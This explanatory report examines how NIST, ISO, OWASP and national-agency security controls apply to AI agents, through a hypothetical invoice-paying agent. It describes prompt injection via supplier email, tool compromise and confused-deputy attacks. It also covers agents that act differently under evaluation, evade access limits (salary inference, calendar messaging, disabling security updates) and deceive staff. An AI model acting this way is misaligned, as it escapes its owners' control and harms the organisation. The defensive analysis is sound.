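# Applying existing security and risk controls to AI agents: what carries over, what must be reinterpreted, and where the evidence is still research-grade

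## AI agents, security controls and what a crosswalk compares

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools to pursue a goal it was given. A tool is any function the agent can call to read from the world or change it, such as a mailbox, a database, a browser or a payment service. Organisations that adopt agents already have security controls, which are safeguards they must put in place and an assessor can check. A typical control is to grant each user only the access their job needs. Most of these controls are older than AI agents and were written for staff and conventional software.

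Few organisations could replace all those controls, and national cyber agencies advise them not to. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend handling agents within established security frameworks, because an AI system still runs on software, hardware and networks and faces many of the same threats. They also warn that governance designed for human actors does not always carry over to agents, so someone has to check which controls do.

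The usual tool for applying existing controls to AI agents is a crosswalk, a table that shows which requirements in one framework correspond to which in another, and how closely. It compares the wording of something an agent's owner ought to ensure with the wording of a control the organisation already runs. If the two match, the organisation can reuse its policies, its assessors and some of its paperwork. Because a crosswalk compares only wording, it can't show whether the control would stop a real attack on an agent.

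US federal documents now call AI agents "SI agents" because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI.

### A purchasing agent at work

Suppose a company sets up an agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. Its four tools let it read the supplier mailbox, search the contract store, send email and instruct the company's payment service. The finance manager tells it to pay every invoice that matches a signed contract and to ask about the rest, and the agent then works in a loop.

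1. The manager sets the goal, and a trigger, such as the arrival of new mail, starts the run.
2. The harness, which is the software around the model, assembles the context: the company's standing instructions, the goal, a description of each tool and a record of what has happened so far.
3. The model processes the context and produces text. The text is either a message to a person or a request to call a tool, for instance to search the contracts for a supplier's name.
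4. The harness reads the request and calls the tool, using credentials that the company issued. The model itself never touches the contract store or the bank.
5. The tool returns a result, and the harness adds it to the context.
6. The model runs again on the longer context and picks the next step, until it reports that the job is done or the harness reaches a limit on time, steps or money.

When all goes well, this takes a few turns per invoice. The agent opens a message asking for €4,200, finds the contract, compares price and quantity, orders the payment and tells the supplier that the money is on its way. Nobody programmed that sequence, and if the contract search had come back empty, the model might have asked the manager, looked for a copy in old email or taken the supplier's word for it.

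Everything a tool returns goes into the same context as the manager's instructions, and all of it is text. If a supplier's email contains the sentence "our bank details have changed, please use the new account", the model could treat that as either a claim to check or an order to follow. In an attack called prompt injection, an outsider plants such text so that an agent will treat it as an instruction.

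The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar agent in a hypothetical scenario. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews the permissions only once, at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, modifies contracts and approves payments. This triggers no alarm, and the audit log looks normal, because every action carries the identity of a trusted agent. Security practitioners call this pattern the confused deputy, in which a caller tricks a program into using authority that the caller lacks. Much of this would be familiar to any auditor, since access was too broad and nobody reviewed it after launch. With an agent, however, a carefully worded request may be enough to control how that access is used.

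### The four layers that decide what an agent can do

Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, described an agent as a system of four layers in a letter to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The layers are the model, the tools, the harness and the execution environment, and the letter treats security as a property of the whole system.

In the purchasing agent, the model supplies the judgement, and a better model is less likely to be deceived by the email about new bank details. The tools limit what the agent can do, and the company can withhold a tool or narrow what it does. As Anthropic points out, an agent that makes payments may not need to be able to pay just anyone, so the payment tool might accept only accounts already on the supplier register. The harness runs the loop, and every action passes through it, so it is the natural place for logs and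 automatic checks. The execution environment is the container or machine on which the agent runs. Its rules limit which files the agent can open and which network addresses it can reach, whatever the model attempts.

According to Anthropic, most security evaluation looks at the model, but the harness and the environment do more to determine how much damage a failure causes. If a model falls for a trick, it can do far less damage in a tight sandbox with narrow permissions than on a machine with wide file access and stored passwords. Anthropic sells models, so it has some interest in moving attention away from them, but the reasoning holds up, and the national agencies give much the same advice about isolation and limited access.

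Controls on an agent's environment have a limit. A purchasing agent has to pay suppliers, so any environment that lets it work also lets it pay a genuine supplier for goods that never arrived. No network rule will catch that payment. The model, a check in the harness or payment tool, or a person has to catch it.

### The frameworks

Special Publication (SP) 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. It groups the controls into twenty families with two-letter codes, such as AC for access control and AU for audit and accountability. US federal agencies must implement a minimum set, and many other organisations use the catalogue by choice.

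Few organisations start from the full list of controls. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) offers three preselected sets of security controls, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, and a privacy baseline. The organisation rates how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause, and the highest of the three ratings determines the security baseline. If the company rates a falsified payment as moderate, and a leaked contract or a day's outage as low, the purchasing agent gets the moderate baseline. The company then tailors it by adding, adjusting or removing controls, and must record a reason for each removal.

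An overlay is a published adjustment of this kind for a whole class of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* is a project to write several, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents working together. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* states the project's assumption that the existing controls give a common technical foundation for AI systems, managed with methods similar to those for other software.

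The NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 is more general. It groups the outcomes of a security programme under six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and leaves the choice of controls to the organisation. ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for information security management systems, which are the policies, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to manage its security. Auditors can certify that an organisation meets the standard.

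Zero trust, which NIST describes in SP 800-207, is a design principle. As TechInformed summarises it, the system must authenticate and authorise a request before granting access to any resource, and nobody is trusted merely for being on the right network or using a company-owned machine.

Two of the frameworks are specific to AI. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance on finding, measuring and managing the risks of AI, including harm to people outside the organisation. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, much as ISO/IEC 27001 does for information security, and organisations can seek certification to either standard.

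The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications is a list of risks from a community project on software security. OWASP (2025) drew it up with more than 100 practitioners and researchers. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes the ten risks: hijacked goals, misuse of tools, abuse of identity and privilege, compromised suppliers of tools and components, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. It gives a named case for six of them.

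These documents contain different kinds of items. A control in SP 800-53 is something to build or do, a clause in ISO/IEC 42001 is often a process to run, and an OWASP entry is something that can go wrong. In a crosswalk between them, "corresponds to" may therefore mean that two requirements specify the same safeguard, or only that one safeguard helps against a certain risk.

### What the older controls take for granted

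NIST states some of the assumptions behind its baselines: information stays in a system for a fairly long time, several people use the system, some authorised users are not allowed to see everything, the system is networked and general-purpose, and the organisation has the means to implement the controls. All of these assumptions still hold for the purchasing agent.

NIST also listed conditions that the baselines do not address, starting with insider threats. An organisation that faces insider threats will probably need further controls from the catalogue. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an attacker can use a compromised agent as an insider, with legitimate access, while the agent appears to work normally. By NIST's own account, then, a company that applies only the moderate baseline to its purchasing agent has not addressed this threat. NIST has not revised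 the baselines for agents either. According to its *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls*, the catalogue's August 2025 release added a few controls and left the baselines unchanged.

Other assumptions appear on neither list because nobody needed to state them for conventional systems. One is that a system's behaviour stays fixed. Testing a conventional program before release helps predict its later behaviour because the program will keep doing what it did in the test unless somebody changes it. This assumption fails for agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that identical prompts can lead to different actions because of randomness in the model, differences in context or changes in the environment. Agents may also behave differently during evaluations, which is worse because it biases the test results in a particular direction.

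Older controls also assume a clear line between data and instructions, and that assumption fails for agents. An ordinary accounting program stores, displays and searches a supplier's email, and nothing in the email changes what the program does next. Attackers have crossed that line before, for example by typing database commands into a web form, but programmers can close such holes by keeping commands and input separate. An agent's context has no such separation. As Anthropic concedes, an agent has no reliable way to tell legitimate tool output from instructions hidden inside it.

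Another assumption is that every account is used by either a human being or a predictable program. An organisation can train people, question them and hold them responsible, and it can read a program's code. The purchasing agent has the credentials of a program but something like the discretion of a clerk, so the assumption only partly holds. The account still identifies the agent, and the company can still shut it off, but knowing the account's permissions no longer helps much in predicting how the agent will use them.

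Anthropic gives examples of agents doing harm without any attacker. In one, a user asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person, and the agent deletes both sets when the user meant only the overlap. Another agent has no access to email, so it passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation. A third, barred from the personnel system, works out salaries from budgets and offer letters it is allowed to read. NIST defines a cybersecurity incident as something that happens "without lawful authority", and in all three cases the agent arguably had authority. Anthropic therefore concludes that NIST's frameworks have no category for an authorised agent that does harm when nothing has malfunctioned.

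The conclusion is fair but limited. The five documents that Anthropic examines to support it cover incident response, attacks on machine learning, deliberate misuse, generative AI risks and secure development, but they don't include the SP 800-53 catalogue. A control can limit a harm that its authors did not foresee. For example, a payment limit from that catalogue restricts an agent tricked by an attacker and an agent that has misread its orders equally well.

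In Revision 5 of SP 800-53, NIST kept the outcome in the control statements but removed any mention of whether the system or the organisation must satisfy them. The company can therefore meet the same control by putting its payment ceiling in the harness, in the payment tool or at the bank.

### Three verdicts and two grades of evidence

A control *applies directly* if an organisation can implement and assess it, as written, for an agent. Suppose the company gives the purchasing agent access to contracts but not to personnel files. An assessor tries to open a personnel file with the agent's credentials and fails. The test would be the same if a person normally used those credentials.

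A control *needs reinterpretation* if its aim holds for an agent but its wording, its unit or its test assumes a person or fixed software. For example, finance departments often separate duties by having one clerk enter an invoice and another approve it, so that a fraud needs two dishonest people. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a similar separation for agents, with distinct roles such as reading and acting. But two agents that run on the same model and see the same email may well be fooled in the same way, in which case the second agent's approval adds little protection. Before anyone can assess the control, someone has to decide what makes two agents independent.

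The remaining verdict, *no established counterpart*, applies when an agent requirement addresses a risk that existing controls do not describe. Suppose the manager tells the purchasing agent to clear the backlog before the quarter ends, and the agent pays the disputed invoices along with the rest. Every permission was valid and there was no attack. The company would like to require the agent to check what an instruction was meant to cover, which an access rule cannot do. Someone reading the existing controls broadly could still place the case under risk assessment, where almost anything fits, so this verdict always involves some judgement about how broadly to interpret their wording.

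*Operational evidence* means results measured over time in systems in real use, with people trying to break them. *Research-grade evidence* means support from prototypes, benchmarks, laboratory demonstrations or argument that nobody has yet shown to hold in deployment or against attackers who adapt. Much of the evidence for agents is research-grade. Anthropic told NIST that existing benchmarks tend to test models in isolation, against synthetic attacks, in settings that look nothing like real deployments. The national agencies add that results can shift with small changes in wording.

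Reports of attacks don't fill the gap by themselves. In December 2025 Sotiropoulos and colleagues cited the cases they had named and said the risks were not theoretical. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that the attack routes it described came from its own research and testing rather than from observed incidents. The two might disagree about how common such attacks are, but in either case a successful attack is evidence that a danger is real and doesn't show whether a given control would have stopped it.

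A control's verdict and its grade are independent. For example, the company's payment log records the time, account and amount of every order the agent gives. An audit control that requires such a record applies directly, and the company would pass an assessment on it. But the control's protection against a hijacked agent is still unproven. In the agencies' procurement scenario, a similar log looked normal while the attacker approved payments.

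Conversely, there can be operational evidence for a safeguard that appears in no catalogue. Anthropic first released Claude in Chrome, its web-browsing agent, to about a thousand subscribers, and used what it learned from them to build safeguards before widening access. A staged release can show whether a new safeguard works if someone seriously tries to defeat it and records how often they succeed.

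## The mappings published so far

Organisations can download several crosswalks between agent risks and existing controls. Volunteers, vendors and individual researchers wrote most of them. NIST has promised overlays for agents but had not published a draft by early December 2026.

### How to map one requirement to another

NIST set out a method in its Interagency Report (IR) 8477. An analyst takes a statement from each of two documents, treats each statement as a set of demands, and decides how the two sets overlap. Suppose the company writes a rule that its purchasing agent may pay only suppliers on the register, and compares that rule with an existing control. There are five possible results:

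- *Equal*: the rule and the control demand the same thing.
- *Subset of*: the control contains the whole rule and more besides.
- *Superset of*: the rule contains the whole control and more besides.
- *Intersects with*: they share some content, and each has content the other lacks.
- *No relationship*: they share nothing.

Only the first two allow the company to satisfy its rule just by running the control properly. The classification also depends heavily on the analyst's judgment. For example, the least-privilege control, AC-6, limits access to what a task requires. If paying invoices requires access only to registered suppliers, the rule is a subset of AC-6, but an analyst who thinks the agent sometimes needs to pay a new supplier would say the two only intersect.

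Analysts also record the grounds for each judgement. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)*, which applies NIST's method to a large control catalogue, allows three. Analysts can compare two statements by their wording (syntactic), their meaning (semantic), or what would happen if an organisation carried out both (functional). They make the functional comparison by reasoning, not by testing.

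Some mappings also score the strength of each relationship. *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) version 2.0* (2025), from the same publisher, gives a strength of 10 to a "subset of" link with a broad governance control, and 8 to an "intersects with" link with a control on performance measures. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) OWASP Top 10* (2026), which covers OWASP's separate list of web application risks, gives a strength of 3 to an "intersects with" link between broken access control and continuous monitoring. Set language fits this last link less well. Broken access control is a flaw and monitoring is an activity, so they have no demands in common, and the link can only mean that monitoring might help.

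### Tool misuse, followed through to the controls

Tool misuse is the second risk on OWASP's agentic list. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe it as agents using legitimate tools to produce destructive outputs, and cite Amazon Q, Amazon's AI assistant, as an example. The purchasing agent would misuse a tool if it paid a genuine invoice into a fraudster's account.

*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) provides the material for a full row. It proposes a system that checks each step when agents delegate work to one another. One table links the system's safeguards to the OWASP risks, and another links them to 20 SP 800-53 controls. The paper lists two safeguards against tool misuse. The first, which it links to five access controls, is a rule that no agent may pass on more authority than it received. The second is a list of permitted calls for each agent, with a proxy that blocks all others.

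Joining the two tables gives the first two columns below. The third column applies each control to the purchasing agent.

| SP 800-53 control | Patil's reading for agents | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| AC-2, account management | Register each agent and manage its account from creation to removal | Harm done through a valid, well-managed account |
| AC-3, access enforcement | Authorise the agent's actions | A payment that the rules allow but the company does not owe |
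| AC-4, information flow | Keep personal data away from agents with low trust | Misuse that moves money and no personal data |
| AC-5, separation of duties | Require at least two agents for high-risk operations | Two agents that believe the same false email |
| AC-6, least privilege | Grant the smallest scope each subtask needs | Misuse of the payment access that the subtask does need |

On NIST's scale, each of these controls at best intersects with tool misuse. They can reduce the number of harmful things the agent can do, but they all still allow a permitted payment made for a bad reason. Least privilege comes closest to filling this gap, if the company applies it to individual payments as well as to the payment tool. The *Agent Authority Least Privilege Framework* from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, similarly argues that fixed roles are too crude to limit agents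 because agents choose their own tools.

Patil links no SP 800-53 control to the proxy. This is probably an oversight, because AC-3 requires systems to enforce approved authorisations, and blocking unlisted calls is one way to do so. The more serious problem is that Patil rates the coverage of tool misuse as full while conceding that the proxy cannot detect malicious use of a permitted call. As OWASP describes tool misuse, most of the risk comes from malicious use of permitted tools.

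Joining tables in this way can also pair a risk with an unrelated control, because both can overlap with the same safeguard without overlapping with each other. For example, Patil never pairs AC-4 directly with tool misuse, and AC-4 is in the row only because both are linked to the rule on delegated authority. Chaining small crosswalks into a large one will produce rows like this.

Patil's labels need checking too. Six of the ten OWASP entries have names that differ from OWASP's. Patil calls the fourth risk "uncontrolled autonomy" and rates its coverage as full, but the fourth risk in the OWASP list by Sotiropoulos and colleagues is a compromised supply chain. A company that copied the rating into its records would be claiming protection against supply chain compromise based on a safeguard against uncontrolled autonomy. Patil also labels control PM-25 "insider threat", but in SP 800-53 the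 insider threat programme is PM-12, and PM-25 concerns the use of personal information in testing, training and research.

### Larger crosswalks and the word "covered"

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) is much broader. Its September release links 51 risks from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST and ISO standards and the EU AI Act. An earlier release, the *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, had 41 risks: ten for applications built on language models, ten for agents and 21 for data security. Its 67 mapping files each list the controls in one framework that address the risks in one list.

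In that earlier release, SP 800-53 had no mapping file of its own. Its controls appeared in files for other documents, such as the requirements of FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for government. A row that lists only "AC-6" leaves the company to work out which enhancements, or optional additions that strengthen a control, an agent needs. FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)* lists 131 controls and enhancements in the access control family alone.

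The earlier release came with a web application advertised as giving a coverage score in 60 seconds. Users select the frameworks they implement and see where the gaps are. This score depends on which frameworks a company says it follows, so a careless company and a careful one could get the same result. OWASP also let users upload results from security tools, and the release included 25 sets of runnable attack tests linked to OWASP risks. A company would learn more about its own agent from running one of those tests than from the score.

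OWASP also published a narrower crosswalk in May 2026, between its agentic list and AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026) lets readers look up the requirements that address a risk or the risks that a requirement addresses. It also identifies eight priority areas where AIUC-1 may need new or expanded requirements, including agent identity, containment while the agent runs, monitoring of the system's architecture, attestation of suppliers' components, and controls on data schemas, which define the form that messages and tool calls may take. The gaps are arguably the most useful part of such a crosswalk because they show a company where a certificate would give no assurance. Where a crosswalk does match a risk to a requirement, the company still has to find out whether its own control works.

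Vendors have published their own mappings. Microsoft's *OWASP Agentic Top 10* marks the hijacking of an agent's goals as "Covered" and names a policy engine as the component that addresses it. Patil rates a different system's coverage of the same risk as only partial, because an attacker can rephrase a malicious task until the software that checks intentions accepts it. These labels don't show whether the two systems differ in quality. Microsoft's label identifies which component addresses the risk, but readers would need test results to know how well it does so.

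Patil maps the intent check to the SP 800-53 controls for reviewing audit records and monitoring systems, but the check's effectiveness varied widely under that same mapping. It caught 1.7% of malicious delegations with an off-the-shelf language model and 88.3% after training on 190 examples from government work. Against skilful paraphrasing, the check alone caught 13%, although the system's other safeguards stopped those attacks.

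All of those figures come from Patil's own tests, so they are research-grade evidence. They still measure effectiveness, whereas a crosswalk shows only relevance.

### Sixteen frameworks against 193 threats

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, tried to measure what existing frameworks miss when several agents work together. They wrote an 86-chapter technical description of such systems, then prompted a generative AI model to look for threats in each component and at each boundary between components. This produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI did the first review, and the team revised or removed threats that were redundant, badly described or out of scope.

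The resulting list has 193 main threats in nine categories. The team scored 16 frameworks against each threat on a three-point scale and set 2 as the minimum expected average. Non-determinism, the variation in an agent's behaviour from run to run, had the lowest average, at 1.231. Data leakage was second lowest, at 1.340. Five threats were not covered by any framework. OWASP's agentic work scored highest overall, with 65.3% coverage, while a generative AI toolkit from the US defence department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) scored highest for the development and operation of agents.

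The paper gives OWASP 65.3% coverage overall but also reports that no framework covers a majority of any category. Both can be true if 65.3% is a share of the maximum score. On a scale from 1 to 3, that would be an average of about 1.96, just below the team's minimum, and a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%. The figure is therefore not good evidence that OWASP addresses two-thirds of the threats.

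The method also makes low scores more likely. The prompts required the AI model to explain how each threat differed from risks that NIST and others had already documented for single systems, so the list will naturally contain a lot that older documents leave out. Some entries are also very specific. One concerns browser extensions that capture keystrokes to trigger an approval, which a general framework could cover under browser security without mentioning agents. The team published before finishing the last phase of the study, a literature search for each threat.

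The ranking of the categories is probably more reliable than the scores. Non-determinism ranked last, which is consistent with the failed assumption that a system will keep behaving as it did when tested. A second team would need to use its own threat list to show whether the result holds up.

### NIST's overlays

NIST began its overlay project with a concept paper in August 2025. The project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) until October 2026, when NIST renamed it to comply with the executive order on "Super Intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five proposed use cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, multiple agents, and security controls for AI developers.

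NIST has released an outline only for the predictive AI overlay. Predictive AI estimates an outcome from data, such as when a machine will fail or how well a job candidate will do. NIST (2026) published the outline in January with a schedule that puts the agent overlays last, in one volume for single-agent and multi-agent systems. NIST planned to issue drafts of the methodology and the predictive overlay by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June) and to complete the series in 2027 if resources allowed. In early December, the project page still had only the concept paper and the outline.

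The outline shows how NIST intends to build an overlay. The team starts from NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI and maps those attacks to SP 800-53 controls. It sets apart the controls that an organisation should already have in place under the moderate baseline, then tailors the selected controls to the use case. This can mean changing a control's wording, recommending values for the blanks that organisations fill in, or rewriting its accompanying discussion.

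In the sample table of 11 controls and enhancements, NIST marks every discussion section for changes. It marks the blanks for only one, vulnerability scanning, and doesn't mark the wording of any control. If the agent overlay follows the same pattern, controls that need reinterpretation will keep their present text, and the discussion sections will explain the new reading. That would be convenient for organisations with existing policies, but it would leave assessors with much to decide, since they would be judging agents against text written before agents existed.

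NIST's draft entry for AC-6, for example, extends least privilege to "users, services, models, and pipelines", which makes the model a holder of access rights. But the entry's stated purpose is to ensure that only authorised people can use the model. The company with the purchasing agent also has to consider what the model can access.

For this reason the predictive outline is a poor substitute for an agent overlay. It proposes no controls from the identification and authentication family, while Patil's list for delegating agents has three. The outline therefore gives no advice on how to identify an agent, though this doesn't imply that identity is unimportant, because NIST assumes that organisations already run the moderate baseline, which includes identity controls. The outline does include protection against denial of service, which Patil leaves out as a matter for network infrastructure.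 The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can exhaust an agent system by driving up its use of computing power, memory or tool calls, so an agent overlay should probably include this protection too.

NIST also intends to revisit its assumption about the moderate baseline in light of feedback, and it asks for alternatives in the outline. The assumption matters for agents because the baselines leave out insider threats. NIST also asked whether the overlay should include controls that are not in SP 800-53.

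### What six national agencies ask for first

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026 by six agencies including the Australian Signals Directorate, is the closest thing to official multinational advice on agents. It sorts the risks into five groups (privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability) and gives recommendations for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would seem to exclude an agent that pays invoices on its own.

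An appendix lists security measures that organisations should have in place before introducing agents. Most would suit any modern system: strong authentication, sandboxing, encryption, rate limits, supply chain checks, threat modelling and rehearsed incident plans. Credentials should expire when a job ends, and extra rights granted for a subtask should end with the subtask. The appendix doesn't give control numbers, but someone who knows SP 800-53 could easily match least privilege to AC-6 and the rehearsals to IR-3 (incident response testing).

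Two items are harder to map to existing controls. The agencies want systems designed to be transparent enough for staff to detect signs of deception by the agent, which has no equivalent in conventional software. They also want organisations to use only components that the owner fully understands, including the processes a component might trigger. That is demanding but possible for an ordinary software library. Few agents would qualify if the requirement applied literally to large language models, so an organisation will have to decide what counts as understanding a model. A sensible minimum would be knowing which tools the model can call and what each tool can change.

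The agencies present these measures as prerequisites and don't claim that the measures make an agent safe. They say the relevant standards are immature and the methods for evaluating agents are still evolving. Until both improve, the agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to choose deployments they can contain and reverse.

### Whether to extend the old frameworks

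In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, asked the public for evidence on agent security (NIST, *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, 2026). The questions covered threats, security practices, assessment, limits on the environments where agents run, and wider needs such as research. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review for the Technology Policy Institute, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) counted more than 80 substantive comments.

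The most common position, taken by Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi and several trade associations, among others, was that NIST should add agent-specific material to its existing frameworks. NIST's official summary, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (AI 800-5; Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), reports wide agreement that established security principles remain relevant but need adapting. Commenters also broadly agreed that agents bring new threats and that security concerns are holding back adoption. They suggested that the government offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

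Extending existing frameworks has practical advantages over writing a separate one for agents. Because agents have so much in common with other software, a separate framework would duplicate many existing controls and then diverge from them. Organisations would also have to wait for it, whereas they can apply AC-6 to an agent today.

The number of comments in favour is weaker support than it looks, because many respondents sell cloud services, security products or AI models and have already invested in the existing frameworks. Wallsten and Oh Lam add that if NIST adopts a particular technical design, such as one for agent identity, its inventor could gain a lasting advantage. They expect even a voluntary standard to end up in procurement rules, insurance and negligence cases. The trade association ACT warned that guidance written with the largest firms in mind could shut out small developers.

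Critics of simply extending the old frameworks argue that they rest on wrong assumptions about systems. Nguyen and colleagues list four that they think fail when agents work together: a predictable flow of control, clear boundaries of trust, no memory between runs, and hostile input that defenders can recognise. Microsoft and Anthropic both object that existing definitions of an incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. Microsoft also favours extending the frameworks, so this objection is evidently compatible with extension.

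An example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners helps show where they differ. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime turns off security updates because they require restarts. Nobody attacked the agent, and it may have had every permission it used. Once someone has thought of this case, the organisation can handle it with existing controls, by withholding the right to change update settings or requiring approval for such changes. Harmful shortcuts that nobody has thought of are harder to prevent, because an access rule has to specify what it forbids.

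An overlay could in principle include a new control for those cases, since NIST's template allows controls from outside the catalogue. The control might require an agent to stay within the purpose of its instructions, but assessing an agent against it would be much harder than writing it. Patil argues that no fixed procedure can judge the intent behind ordinary language without any errors, and gives eight task descriptions that each fit both a proper and an improper purpose. For example, "Review historical decision patterns for consistency" could be quality control or an attempt to work out how to get a bad application approved. The argument relies partly on an analogy with a theorem about computer programs and is not a proof, but the examples are persuasive. An assessor could still run many trials and count the failures, and NIST or the organisation would then have to decide how many to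 accept.

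## Agent identity, credentials and delegated authority

A rule about what an agent may do works only if every system it calls, such as the payment service or the contract store, can tell which agent is calling and whom it is working for. Organisations manage this for staff and ordinary software with accounts and credentials (the passwords, keys and certificates that prove who is using an account). SP 800-53 covers these in AC-2 (account management), IA-4 (identifiers), IA-5 (passwords, keys and other authenticators) and IA-9 (identification of services and applications). Most of this carries over to an agent that works inside one company, but it becomes harder to apply when the agent acts for a person or hands work to another agent.

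### What applies as written

An assessor can check four requirements on the purchasing agent much as on any other program.

| Requirement | SP 800-53 | ISO/IEC 27001, Annex A | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique identity | IA-4, IA-9 | 5.16, identity management | Confirm that no person or other program uses the agent's account |
| Inventory | AC-2, CM-8 | 5.9, inventory of assets | Find the agent, its owner and its permissions in the register |
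| Short-lived credentials | IA-5 | 5.17, authentication information | Copy a payment token and try it the next day |
| Revocation | AC-2, IA-5 | 5.18, access rights | Disable the account and time how long tool calls still succeed |

*Agent Identity & Governance*, an anonymous online reference, maps the same requirements to mostly the same SP 800-53 controls. One of these, IA-9, is easy to miss because NIST's baselines do not select it at any impact level, so a company that runs only the moderate baseline has to add it.

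IA-5 lets each organisation decide how often to replace credentials, so it can set a five-minute lifetime without changing the control's wording. In practice, lifetimes are often much longer. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), written by a group of identity specialists, reports that some agents in production use tokens that last four months, and recommends lifetimes of minutes. Short lifetimes also make revocation more effective, because a service that checks only a token's signature and expiry date will accept it until it expires, even after staff have disabled the account.

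Many agents use API keys, which are fixed strings that a program sends with each request. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of 27 August 2026, points out that an API key does not prove identity, because anyone who obtains it can use it. Developers often leave keys readable in configuration files and logs. A company may struggle to stop using API keys entirely, because direct access to most language models still required one in March, according to the OpenID Foundation.

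Organisations have long used these controls in ordinary software, and NIST traces many serious incidents to lost or misused long-lived tokens. This is good evidence that short lifetimes limit the damage from a stolen credential. They do little when a fraudster deceives an agent, because the agent is using its own valid credentials.

SP 800-63, NIST's digital identity guidelines, carries over less well because NIST wrote it for people. It covers how to verify a person's identity and how strongly to authenticate them at each login. The company can apply it to the finance manager who starts the agent, but the agent has no identity documents to inspect, and nobody has yet settled what would count as strong authentication for one.

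### Whose authority, and whose responsibility

The purchasing agent acts as itself when a new email starts a run overnight, but on the finance manager's behalf when the manager asks it to clear a batch of invoices. Organisations blur this difference when they give the agent a person's login. Members of the OpenID Foundation's group described private equity firms whose AI assistants read deal documents under partners' logins, and insurers whose agents decided claims while logged in as human adjusters. If such an agent does something wrong, investigators can't tell from the records whether the agent or the person did it. The group gives no counts, so its examples show that the practice exists but not how common it is.

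OAuth, a widely used standard for granting limited access without sharing a password, can already distinguish the two. Its token exchange extension allows *impersonation*, in which the agent receives a token that names only the manager, and *delegation*, in which the token names the manager as the subject and the agent as the actor. An agent that works for someone should therefore use delegation to meet the requirement for a unique identity. An agent that runs on an employee's laptop under the employee's own account does not meet this requirement by default.

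Account ownership must also be reinterpreted. AC-2 requires someone to manage each account, and organisations normally close a person's account when that person leaves. An agent has no leaving date, so the company has to review its account when the owner changes jobs or the work ends. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical procurement agent that a team sets up in a hurry on an existing account with broad permissions and no named sponsor. Within two weeks, the agent has broken spending rules and changed suppliers' bank details, and the finance system has approved the changes automatically. Naming a sponsor would not have blocked any of this, but it would have made one person responsible for asking why an agent that raises orders could edit bank details.

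Some agents also create sub-agents, temporary agents that handle part of a task and then stop. AC-2 requires someone to approve each new account, which is impractical if one run creates dozens. The company could instead approve a template that caps permissions and have the harness register each sub-agent created from it. An assessor would then have to accept approval of the template as approval of every account made from it.

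### One delegated payment, step by step

Workload identity gives a running program an identity based on what it is and where it runs, so nobody has to store a password in it. SPIFFE is an open standard for issuing such identities. SPIFFE and OAuth token exchange could together handle the manager's request to pay the €4,200 invoice as follows.

1. The manager signs in, and the company's identity provider issues a token that names the manager.
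2. The harness starts on a company server. A local SPIFFE service inspects the running program, for instance which software image it came from and which system account runs it. If these match a registered entry, the service issues a short-lived credential that names the program as the purchasing agent.
3. The harness sends both credentials to the company's token server. It presents the manager's token as the subject and its own as the actor, and asks for permission to pay this supplier up to €5,000.
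4. The token server verifies both, looks up whether this agent may act for this manager, and decides what to allow. It issues a new token that names them both, works only at the payment service and expires in five minutes.
5. The harness calls the payment service with the new token and proves that it holds a matching secret key. A thief with only a copy of the token could not do this.
6. The payment service checks the signature, the expiry date and the limit, makes the payment and records both names.

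The standards define these messages, but the company has to write the policy that the token server applies. Basic OAuth permissions are also rather coarse, often a single label such as "payments". A €5,000 limit for one supplier needs an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which NIST describes as a response to this problem.

If the harness keeps the tokens out of the model's context, an injected instruction cannot make the model reveal them. But all six steps would still succeed if the invoice were for goods that never arrived, because the company allows that payment.

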